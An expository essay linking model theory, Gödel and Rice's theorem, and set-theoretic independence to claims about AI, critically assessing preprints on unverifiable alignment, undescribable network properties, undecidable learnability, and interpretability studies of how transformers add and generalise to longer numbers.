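Claims about what is provable or consistent are claims about finite strings of symbols, and Gödel's coding turns them into claims about numbers. In the 1990s Putnam used this connection against philosophers who treat mathematical truth as a matter of convention. Koellner developed a similar objection in *Truth in Mathematics*. If there is a fact about whether Peano's axioms are consistent, there is also a fact about whether the sentence of arithmetic that expresses their consistency is true.

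*Arithmetical pluralism and the objectivity of syntax* (Picollo and Waxman, 2024) examines whether a pluralist about arithmetic can answer this. Such a pluralist thinks that we could add either "Peano arithmetic is consistent" or its negation to the axioms, and that each resulting theory would be true in its own language. The pluralist compares this to geometry, where "parallel lines never meet" is true of Euclid's lines and false of lines in some other geometries.

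Internal categoricity does not refute the pluralist. It showed that Kurt and Michael must agree once they share a vocabulary, but the pluralist's two theories belong to different languages. If Kurt translates Michael's words into his own, he can prove that his numbers match at least an initial part of Michael's. To prove that they match all of Michael's numbers, he has to apply Michael's induction rule to his own word "number". But if Michael's numbers extend further than Kurt's, then what Michael understands by Kurt's word also extends further. Parsons suggested that speakers normally take each other's words at face value. Picollo and Waxman reply that this presumption no longer holds when the speakers disagree about the principles of arithmetic, as they do here.

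Some pluralists try to keep the facts about proof definite while leaving the rest of arithmetic open. Justin Clarke-Doane has discussed a proposal to accept only theories that never prove a false claim of the form "this program stops". That excludes any theory that proves Peano arithmetic inconsistent. But other facts about theories are more complex, such as whether a theory proves that some number lacks a property while also proving, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it has the property. Picollo and Waxman argue that a pluralist who wants all such facts to be definite must require theories to be right about the whole of arithmetic, which leaves only one theory.

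Hartry Field proposed stopping at the lowest level, where claims involve only "all" or only "some". Picollo and Waxman think this is too restrictive, because it is sensible to say that whatever string anyone writes, a longer one is possible. Engineers also need claims above that level, such as "the server eventually answers every request", which means that for every request there is some step at which the answer arrives.

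Jared Warren, who defends pluralism, accepts that a theory is definitely either consistent or inconsistent, but denies that the same sentence expresses consistency in every language. He imagines a Martian whose arithmetic includes the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". He argues that we should not translate this sentence word for word, just as a Euclidean should not take a non-Euclidean's "line" to mean a Euclidean line. The Martian's claim that some number codes a proof of a contradiction can then be true in Martian without conflicting with our claim that no finite string proves one.

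Picollo and Waxman agree that this defeats the original objection. They then combine it with ideas from the categoricity proof to argue that pluralism about arithmetic still leads to pluralism about proof. They consider the result coherent as long as the two vary together, so that the Martian's different numbers come with a different notion of "finite string". Whether Peano's axioms are consistent then also depends on the language. A pluralist who accepts this can no longer say that the rules and proofs are fixed and only a further infinite meaning is missing, because which strings count as proofs is not fixed either.

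## Whether the limits of axioms reach trained systems

The theorems behind these disputes concern theories and the structures that make them true. A trained network is not a list of sentences, and training does not consist of writing axioms, but several recent papers apply the theorems to AI systems and conclude that people cannot fully specify, verify or understand those systems. To assess such an argument, we need to identify what serves as the theory, what serves as the structure that makes it true, and which premise leads to the conclusion. We also need to check whether the argument still holds at finite precision. Computers store each of a network's numbers with a fixed number of digits, so a real network has only finitely many internal states.

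### Tax law with uncountably many words

*A Multimodal AI System* (2025), a preprint about tax software, applies the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem directly. In the planned software, a language model interprets a user's question and passes it to a program that derives answers from rules, such as the rule that an ordinary and necessary business expense is deductible. The preprint treats the rules as a theory, and a domain of words and their meanings as a model of that theory. Because language changes, a user might ask about something that lawmakers had no word for. *A Multimodal AI System* argues that the rules still work in such cases because they also have models with uncountably many elements.

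This depends on the assumption that a language model works with uncountably many word meanings. Even if people keep adding meanings over infinitely many years, the total is countable if they add finitely many each year, because we can list them year by year. The theorem doesn't turn a countable infinity of meanings into an uncountable one either. It only provides a second, larger structure in which the same sentences are true, and adds nothing to the language people speak. A computer's vocabulary is finite in any case. The user wants to know whether the rule about expenses covers, say, a robot, and the existence of a larger structure doesn't settle that.

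### From unintended models to unverifiable systems

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of an AI system with fully general abilities. One step of the argument is that proving a system safe requires a formal theory, which has unintended (nonstandard) models if it is first-order and no complete set of proof rules if it is second-order. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that some systems will be safe even though we cannot prove it.

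Here the verifier reasons in a theory whose intended model is the natural numbers, which can encode programs and everything they do. The theory also has unintended models, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them, because it follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The proofs we can find still hold for the ordinary numbers despite these models. The preprint also defines Peano arithmetic as a structure, the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, and claims that first-order logic does not contain it. This confuses the theory with its model, since Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory.

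Most of the argument rests on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can correctly judge every program on a non-trivial question about what it does. (A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.)

For example, suppose we had a checker that could determine whether any given program ever deletes a backup. For any program Q that cannot delete the backup itself, we could write a new program that runs Q and then deletes the backup if Q stops. The new program deletes the backup exactly when Q stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether Q stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

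Rice's theorem sets a different kind of limit from the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. Even all the first-order truths about an infinite structure don't determine which structure they describe. By contrast, a program's code and input determine everything it will do, and Rice's theorem only rules out a single method for predicting this in every case. It is therefore relevant to an operator's worry that nobody can check whether a system obeys, but not to the worry that the system has the wrong meaning for "never".

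It also leaves open whether we can verify a particular program. A short proof by induction shows that the two-state machine that answered "Is every object blue?" is correct for lists of any length. Someone who wants a verifiable system can try to build one that comes with such a proof.

Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem does not apply to them directly. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that we could in principle verify any one finite system by searching through all its states. He reports that in 2025 Melo and colleagues proposed restricting AI systems to machines that are guaranteed to stop, which would make such a search possible. He answers with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list exactly the first-order sentences true in all finite structures. He thinks a safety certificate would have to cover every finite configuration of hardware, because a system that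 rewrites itself might end up in any of them.

The finite version of Gumbau Mezquita's argument depends on there being no limit on memory. If we set any limit, such as all the storage on Earth, there are only finitely many configurations, and we could in principle check them all, though the amount of work is still a serious obstacle. He compares the problem to chess, which is finite but has around 10⁴⁴ positions. He also argues that, on a standard assumption about computational difficulty, there is no fast method of checking even one finite system for some safety requirements. But he notes that this concerns the worst cases and does not make every requirement hard to check.

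Gumbau Mezquita's preprint then covers systems that modify themselves, where a fixed rule turns each program into a successor. He uses Rice's theorem to show that, under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the same safety status as its successor. He infers that no algorithm can take a system known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe, and therefore that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

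His own example shows that this does not follow. A program counts as safe there if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule creates a program's successor by keeping its answer for the input 0 and removing all the others. The successor of a safe program is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. No algorithm can determine which programs are safe in this sense, but the inference takes that as already known.

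For some other rules, the successor's safety is undecidable even if we know that the current system is safe. But designers can choose the rule. For example, they could require each successor to pass its output through a filter that removes any command to delete the backup. The system could then keep changing its behaviour forever without deleting the backup. The theorem does not cover this rule because it applies only to rules that make at least one safe system unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita describes such protective measures as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness. That may be true, but the filter is much less restrictive than requiring the system to stop changing.

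Another preprint, *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025), similarly argues from measures of information that no specification can completely capture harm. The specification corresponds to the theory, and the true verdicts about what is harmful correspond to the model. Young compares the uncertainty in these verdicts with how much of it the specification removes, and claims that some must always remain because harm is defined outside the specification.

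This premise is not enough. Suppose a hospital decides that any dose of a drug above 50 milligrams counts as harmful, and a programmer copies the rule into the hospital's software. The decision is external to the software, yet the software's output matches it in every case. It may still be impossible to write down everything people mean by harm, but the reason would have to be something specific to harm. The argument doesn't use infinity, so finite precision doesn't affect it.

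### Counting a network's properties

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of their case is a counting argument. At each stage of processing, a network's state is a list of numbers called activations. We can treat a property of these states, such as "the network is representing Paris", as the set of states that have it. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so there are only countably many. But if there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many sets of states, by a general form of Cantor's diagonal argument, so some properties have no description.

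The descriptions correspond roughly to the theory, and the states with all their properties correspond to the model. But the argument does not use the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, and it needs infinitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have only finitely many states, so every property has a description, even if it is just a list of the states that have the property.

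They argue that a gap in description length remains. A tiny layer with ten activations of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰ possible states, or about 10⁴⁸. A system with N states has 2ᴺ properties, but there are fewer than 2ᴺ binary strings shorter than N digits. So at least one property of this layer needs a description at least about 10⁴⁸ binary digits long, and most need descriptions nearly as long.

However, a network cannot use most of these properties either. If a property affects what a network does, then the network's weights, the program that runs them and an instruction about where to look together describe it. This description is finite and far shorter than 10⁴⁸ digits. The counting argument therefore gives no reason to think that the properties a network uses require extremely long descriptions.

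Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that it does. They distinguish the possible properties from the ones a network uses, and leave it to experiments to discover whether a network uses any that fall outside human concepts. They suggest looking for internal patterns that recur across contexts and have predictable effects when researchers alter them, but for which every attempt to say what they track fails. This seems a sensible research programme, but it does not need the counting argument. A researcher could give such a pattern's exact coordinates and still not know what it meant.

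### Why "some real numbers must be undefinable" is not simple

Even with infinitely many states, the counting argument is not straightforward. An object is definable if some formula is true of it and of nothing else. Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, prove that if ZFC has a model, it has one in which every object is definable, including every real number. They call such a model pointwise definable. Mathematicians often conclude that some real numbers are undefinable because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many definitions. This conclusion, which rests on the same counting argument, is false in a pointwise definable model.

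The construction resembles the proof of the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem:

1. Start with a model M in which a formula defines an ordering of all the sets, such that whenever some set meets a condition, a first one does. The universe of constructible sets has an ordering like this.
2. Let M₀ consist of all the definable objects in M.
3. Suppose something in M meets a condition that mentions only objects in M₀. We can define the first such thing in the ordering, so it is also in M₀.
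4. M₀ therefore contains a witness for every true "some" claim about its objects, so exactly the same sentences are true in M₀ as in M. The formula that defines each object in M also defines it in M₀.

M₀ is countable, but "the real numbers are uncountable" is true in it, as in Skolem's paradox. M₀ contains no undefinable real numbers. Anything we can prove from the axioms of ZFC is true in M₀, so we can't prove from them that some real numbers are undefinable, as *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension* (2022) explains.

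The argument fails when we try to list the definable numbers. Listing them requires matching each formula with the number it defines, and that requires stating in the language of set theory that a formula is true of a number. Tarski proved that no formula can express truth for the whole language it belongs to. We can match the formulas with the numbers of M₀ from outside M₀, but the matching is not an object in M₀.

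The counting argument does work for a fixed, more limited language, such as one that describes activations using only +, × and <. Set theory can express truth for that language, so we can prove that some sets of states have no description in it. But we can then use Cantor's diagonal argument to describe one of those sets in a richer language. Pierucci and colleagues allow descriptions in any combination of ordinary language, mathematics and code. When descriptions can be that broad, the claim that some properties have no description is not an ordinary theorem.

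None of this shows that every real number is definable. As with Skolem's paradox, someone who believes in a single universe of all sets can dismiss M₀ as an unintended model. They can also adopt a stronger theory with a word for truth in the language of set theory, and prove that some numbers are undefinable in that language. The same question then arises about the stronger theory's language.

### A learning task that set theory does not settle

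*Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning task and proves that the ZFC axioms, if consistent, do not settle whether the task is learnable.

The motivating example is a website choosing an advertisement. Each advertisement interests a certain set of people, and the owner wants the one whose set covers as much of the site's traffic as possible, but has seen only a sample of visitors. In the general task, called estimating the maximum (EMX), a learner receives a sample from an unknown probability distribution and must choose a set from a given family whose probability is close to the highest in that family.

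In the undecidable case, the visitors are points in the interval from 0 to 1, and the learner can choose any finite set of points. The distribution gives all its probability to finitely many points, so some finite set has probability 1. The sample size d is fixed in advance, and for every such distribution the learner must have at least a 2/3 chance of choosing a set with probability above 2/3.

A learner that chooses only the sampled points fails if the distribution is spread evenly over a million points. It can't choose the whole interval either, because the interval isn't finite, so it has to include some points outside the sample.

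This is easy if the points are natural numbers. The learner can draw three numbers and choose every number up to the largest. If it draws 4, 9 and 2, it chooses 0 to 9. Let t be the smallest number such that the numbers above t have a total probability below 1/3. The learner succeeds if at least one of its three numbers is t or higher. The numbers from t upwards have a total probability of at least 1/3, so the chance that all three are below t is at most (2/3)³ = 8/27, which is less than 1/3.

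### Keeping the larger of two numbers

Ben-David and colleagues reduce the question to a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends some of them to Bob, who must name a finite set containing all the points she received. If she receives two natural numbers, she can send just the larger one. For example, if she has 4 and 9, she sends 9 and Bob names every number from 0 to 9. A strategy that always lets Alice reduce m + 1 points to m is an example of what they call a monotone compression scheme. They prove that a learner exists exactly when such a scheme exists for some m.

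To get a scheme from a learner that samples d points, let m be at least 3d/2. When Bob receives m points, he names them and every point in any set the learner would choose from a sample of d of them. Alice starts with m + 1 points and looks for one she can leave out because Bob will name it anyway. Suppose there is no such point. Then whenever the learner samples d of the m + 1 points, the set it chooses contains none of the others. If the distribution is spread evenly over the m + 1 points, that set has probability at most d/(m + 1), which is less than 2/3. The learner would fail on every sample, so Alice must have a point she can leave out.

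In the other direction, Alice can use a scheme repeatedly to reduce a sample of any size to m points. Bob's set then covers the whole sample, although it is determined by only m points. If the sample is large enough, a set like this very probably covers most of the distribution too.

### How the size of the continuum enters

Keeping the larger number doesn't work for numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below 0.9. But suppose the continuum hypothesis is true. We can then put the real numbers in an order, different from their usual one, in which each has only countably many before it, as in Freiling's argument about darts. For each number x, we also fix a list of the numbers before it in this order.

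Alice can now reduce three numbers to two. She keeps the one that comes last in the order, x, and whichever of the other two is further down x's list. Bob names x and every number on x's list up to and including the other number he received. His set is finite and contains all three numbers.

Alice cannot reduce two real numbers to one, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose she could, and let F(y) be the finite set that Bob names when he receives y. Take any countably infinite set Y of real numbers. Together, the sets F(y) for all y in Y contain only countably many numbers, so some real number x is in none of them. If Alice has x and a member y of Y, she must send x, because F(y) does not contain x. F(x) must therefore contain every y in Y, which is impossible because F(x) is finite and Y is infinite.

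Each further infinite size requires Alice to keep one more point. Writing ℵ₀ for the size of the natural numbers, the pattern is:

| Size of the domain | Best compression |
|---|---|
| ℵ₀ | two points to one |
| ℵ₁ | three points to two |
| ℵ₂ | four points to three |
| larger than ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and all the later ℵₖ | none |

A learner for the interval therefore exists exactly when the size of the continuum is ℵₖ for some natural number k. ZFC doesn't settle whether it is. In Gödel's constructible universe the size is ℵ₁, so a learner exists. Set theorists have also used Cohen's method to build models in which the continuum is larger than every ℵₖ, so no learner exists. Learnability is not equivalent to the continuum hypothesis, because a learner exists in Cohen's model with ℵ₂ real numbers, where the hypothesis is false. But *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*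 (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) points out that a scheme reducing samples to two points exists exactly when the hypothesis is true.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no measure like the VC dimension determines which families are learnable in EMX. The VC dimension of a family of yes-or-no rules is the largest number of points to which the rules can give every possible pattern of answers, and the family is learnable, in the standard sense, exactly when this number is finite. Three points and eight rules, one for each pattern, are enough to prove that the dimension is at least 3. The result covers any measure whose lower bounds can be proved this way, with finitely many points and sets. The proof compares two models of set theory that have the same real numbers, one inside the other. Only the larger model contains a pairing that makes the size of the continuum ℵ₁. Any such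 measure has the same value in both models, but only the larger one contains a learner.

In this theorem, the theory is ZFC and its models are universes of sets. The learner is a function that exists in only some of those universes, so the theorem does not concern what a trained system's concepts mean. The theorem also does not hold at finite precision. If a computer stores each point in 64 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁴ points, and the learner can choose them all without looking at the sample.

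A press release from the University of Waterloo (2019) claimed that no mathematical method could determine whether an AI-based tool could handle a given task in this setting. This claim goes well beyond the theorem, which concerns one family of sets and allows learners that no computer could run.

### Learners that no program can run

Ben-David and colleagues traced the undecidability to the definition of learning, which requires that a suitable function exists but not that an algorithm can compute it. Alice's strategy for real numbers uses an order and infinitely many lists, which exist by the axiom of choice, but the axiom gives no rule for producing them.

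*Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (Hart, 2019) proves that no reasonably explicit rule will work. Suppose Alice's choice is continuous, so that a small enough change in her three numbers never affects whether she drops the smallest, the middle or the largest. We can gradually turn any three different numbers into any other three without any two becoming equal along the way. Alice must therefore always drop the number in the same position, say the largest. She then sends 0.2 and 0.5 whenever her third number is above 0.5, so Bob would have to name infinitely many possible numbers.

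Hart extends this to all Borel functions, a class that includes the continuous functions and everything we can build from them by repeatedly taking limits. No learner in this class exists, whatever the size of the continuum. He suggested changing the title of the 2019 paper to "EMX-learning is impossible". The result also rules out ordinary programs that work with real numbers through successive approximations, because the functions they compute are continuous. He adds that the website never needed real numbers, because its owner could label visitors with fractions, which are countable, and use the same compression as for natural numbers.

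In 2020 Sushant Agarwal and colleagues, including Ben-David, began to develop a theory in which every learner must be a program. They expected this to rule out independence results of the same type. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) shows that another kind of undecidability remains. In this theory, the inputs are natural numbers, and a program lists the rules in each family. If some families are learnable and others are not, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether its family is learnable.

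So ZFC also leaves some cases unsettled, assuming it proves no false sentences of arithmetic. If it settled them all, we could decide any case by searching ZFC's proofs until we found one that the family is learnable or one that it isn't.

Matthias Caro had already constructed a family in 2021 whose VC dimension is finite exactly when ZFC is consistent. A simple program can define a family with the same property. The program searches for a contradiction in ZFC and, until it finds one, lists only the rule that answers "no" to every input. If it finds a contradiction, it then lists every rule that answers "yes" to only finitely many inputs, which makes the VC dimension infinite. If ZFC is consistent, the family has only one rule and is trivially learnable, but ZFC cannot prove that it is learnable.

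Anyone who trusts ZFC thinks this family is learnable, since it is unlearnable only in models with nonstandard numbers. Sterkenburg expects most scholars in the field to find it implausible that such a case has no answer merely because it comes out differently in nonstandard models. The continuum hypothesis is much more controversial. He points out that Ben-David and colleagues compare only models with the same arithmetic, and that they take a disputed philosophical position when they conclude that EMX learning has no dimension because these models differ about the continuum.

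Requiring learners to be programs also has consequences that don't involve unsettled axioms. One family of rules has a rule for each number s, which answers "yes" to x if program x, run on its own number, stops within s steps. Given two programs, no rule in the family can answer "yes" only to the one that takes longer, so the VC dimension is 1. The standard theory therefore counts the family as learnable, but Sterkenburg proves that no program can learn it, even one that may answer with rules from outside the family. With a fixed limit on the inputs, this obstacle disappears, because a program could contain a finite table of all the patterns of answers that the rules give. Whether a real learner could find the right pattern would then depend on how many examples and how much computing time it had.

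## What trained networks compute beyond their training range

Any finite set of sums also fits quus and infinitely many other functions, so a network that learns to add from examples does so partly because of its inductive bias. Experiments can test whether training favours the intended rule, and arithmetic is convenient for this because everyone agrees on the right answers. Some researchers use mechanistic interpretability to look for the method inside a network that adds. Others test networks on longer numbers than those in training and count the mistakes.

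### Adding on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies the best-understood case, small transformers trained to add modulo a fixed number. Transformers, the design behind current language models, split their input into tokens, such as words or groups of digits, and turn each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, partly by combining information from different tokens.

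*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes a network trained to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the training data contained some of them. At first the network memorised those answers and did badly on the rest. After much more training it got the rest right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

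Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights:

1. The network turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k, and stores its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the angles for a and b with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The result represents the angle for a + b.
3. It scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between this angle and the angle for c. The right answer has a difference of zero and so gets the highest score.

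With a single k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network uses several values of k at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) puts the number between three and eight. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by deleting parts of the computation and measuring the effect. They also found that the general method formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, which later training removed.

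This is good evidence that training can favour a general rule over a memorised table that fits the same examples. However, the rule covers only 12,769 sums, and anyone can check them all. The network has no token for 113 or any larger number, so it can't agree with the intended rule up to some size and then depart from it. Training can also produce other methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites earlier work in which different training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task.

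### How language models add small numbers

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and researchers disagree about how they do it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights, using problems where each number was a single token. They ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's output with its output from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. They considered the component important if this had a large effect on the answer.

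Researchers call the important components a circuit. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues kept the circuit and replaced everything else with average values, which preserved 96% of the network's performance by their measure. They then looked at individual neurons, the units that make up a layer. An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a simple pattern in the numbers. For instance, one neuron is most active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, which ends up highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the networks neither follow a robust algorithm nor recall memorised answers.

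Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to the clock. They tested GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The networks got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. They represented each number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line records rough size. The circle of period 10 puts 3, 13 and 23 at the same point, so it records the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the networks add by rotating around these circles.

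To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted the helix's version of the right one. At best this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the network's own internal state and 6.13 when they inserted a general-purpose summary of that state. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. On three other tasks, including integer division, the general-purpose summary did better than the helix, so the helix may be only part of how these networks represent numbers.

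The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that responds when both numbers are odd is responding to a feature with period 2, and one that responds to a range of results is responding to something like position along the line. The helix better supports the claim that the networks add, because rotation works the same way for every pair, but it doesn't show what they do with larger numbers. GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, which suggests it handles three-digit numbers differently. It also gets almost a fifth of the two-digit sums wrong, so anyone who says it adds has to count those answers as mistakes in adding.

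*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a clearer rival to addition. People add from right to left because of the carries, but language models write the leftmost digit of an answer first. The study found that they use only the next column to the right to predict a carry. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so the tens column carries only if the units column does. A model that ignores the units may therefore begin its answer with 3.

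Looking one column ahead usually gives the right digit, since only 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9. This is a real example of a procedure that agrees with addition most of the time but not always. Unlike quus, it fails on ordinary three-digit sums, where a tester can easily find the errors.

### Longer numbers

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested larger systems on sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits each. They generated 100 random problems for each length and asked for only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other language models, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually computed the sum with a short program, and failed only when it didn't use the program or copied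 the result wrongly. These systems date from 2024 and 2025, so we can't tell from the results how well the strongest current ones add.

Two kinds of slip explain 87.9% of the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One is misalignment, where the network adds the numbers as if one had moved a few places sideways. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and a leftover group of one or two makes alignment harder. The other slip is a wrong carry in a column that adds up to 9 or 10.

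Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors often fit a simple formula. If a network errs independently at each borderline column with probability p, it gets all n such columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline. With p at 1%, a network would get a 75-digit sum with 15 borderline columns right 86% of the time, and a 750-digit sum with 150 of them right 22% of the time.

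A system that had learned the right rule but made occasional mistakes would therefore also fail on almost all very long sums, so a fall in accuracy with length is not enough to show that a model follows some other rule. The kinds of error are more informative, and many of them here look like faulty long addition. The fit is imperfect, though, and Bie and colleagues conclude that language models have not found a reliable way to add.

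Results also depend on how much the network writes before it answers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the most reasoning allowed and with little or none.

| Network | Addition, most reasoning | Addition, least | Multiplication, most reasoning | Multiplication, least |
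|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 76.6 | 97.8 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 92.4 | 74.6 | 63.6 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 92.0 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0 | 82.2 | 42.2 | 20.6 |

GPT-5 multiplies almost perfectly when it can write out intermediate steps, but with the same weights it can hardly multiply at all when it can't. "The function that the network has learned" is therefore ambiguous until we specify how much the network may write.

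A network's size also affects how far it computes correctly. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures a "zero-error horizon", the problem size up to which a network makes no mistakes. For multiplication in the Qwen2.5 family, this horizon hardly moved between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, then grew steadily at 32 and 72 billion. The small networks did clearly better on problems that appear in the training text than on others, while the larger ones had relatively more trouble with carrying. We would expect this pattern if small networks mostly recall products and large ones work them out.

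### When short examples are enough

A network generalises in length if it learns from short inputs and then handles longer ones correctly. More training data does not guarantee this. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2021 in which networks with up to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did carry over to 60-digit ones, but extra data made little difference beyond a certain amount.

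*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed that length generalisation, meaning success on inputs longer than those seen in training, depends mostly on the task. It conjectured that transformers generalise in length on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations are easy for a transformer to carry out at any length. Counting and sorting have such programs. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), nobody knows of one for ordinary addition, for copying text with repeated words, or for parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The 2023 study used the conjecture to improve results on addition and parity, and obtained the first strong length generalisation on them by transformers trained from scratch.

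In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner considers every transformer that gives the right output for all inputs up to length n/2, and picks one that is nearly as simple as possible. Simple here means having few layers, small weights, low precision and little interaction between distant positions. Huang and colleagues proved that, for a certain class of tasks, once n is large enough, the learner's choice is correct for all inputs up to length n.

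The proof resembles the argument about short programs. For a task in this class, only finitely many algorithms are simple enough for the learner to choose, and training on long enough inputs rules out all the wrong ones.

The class includes everything we can write in C-RASP, a language whose programs count how many positions so far meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, a program can test whether "every object is blue" is true by counting the objects that are not blue and checking that the count is 0. The theorem therefore covers the task that Asher and colleagues claimed language models could not learn, as long as the learner is ideal.

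Addition is outside the class. Suppose Alice has the first half of an input and Bob the second. For any task in the class, Alice can tell Bob everything he needs in a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. But if Bob has to add his 1,000-digit number to Alice's, he needs all her digits, which take about 3,300 bits, and the message grows in proportion to the number of digits. The ideal learner would have to keep choosing more complex transformers for longer sums, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it ever settles on addition.

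Huang and colleagues also trained transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them on inputs up to length 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 simple formal languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to longer inputs on those 13 languages and failed to on the other four, which include parity. The training settings were chosen partly by accuracy on lengths up to 100, so only inputs longer than that were a real test. In earlier experiments, LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one item at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, did well on all 17 languages. So two networks trained on the same short strings can give different answers on long ones, because their designs favour different rules.

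The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough, but doesn't give that length. Yang and colleagues proved that for C-RASP programs with two or more layers of counting, no algorithm can calculate it in general, even with an upper limit on the size of the program to be learned. If an algorithm could, we could tell whether two programs always agree by comparing them on every string up to that length. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, we can write a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. We could then determine whether a solution exists by comparing this program with one that accepts nothing, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

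This limit applies only to transformers whose precision grows with the input. For fixed-precision transformers, which are closer to real ones, Yang and colleagues proved that a training length exponential in the size of the program is always enough, and in the worst case necessary. Even this result assumes that the learner has every example up to that length and fits them all perfectly. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the examples needed to an exponential number, and still describes C-RASP as the most predictive account of length generalisation that its authors know of.

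### One network, many explanations

Someone who can't test a network on every input might hope to find the rule it follows by examining its internal workings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits.

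The researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 different ways that fitted the neurons' activity. The researchers also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where its states matched an algorithm's steps, even after those states were altered. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When the hidden layers went from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

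These explanations differ in how the network computes XOR, but in all of them it does compute XOR, which has only four possible inputs. The result therefore does not show that a network that appears to add might be computing quus. But it does weaken a common inference from a network's internal structure to its behavior on untested inputs. If a circuit that looks like carrying is one of many interpretations that fit the tests, finding it gives less reason to expect the network to carry correctly at 100 digits.

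Later work suggests that the problem also occurs outside toy models, but how serious it is remains unclear. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but reports that the circuits implemented the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternatives were common when a language model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

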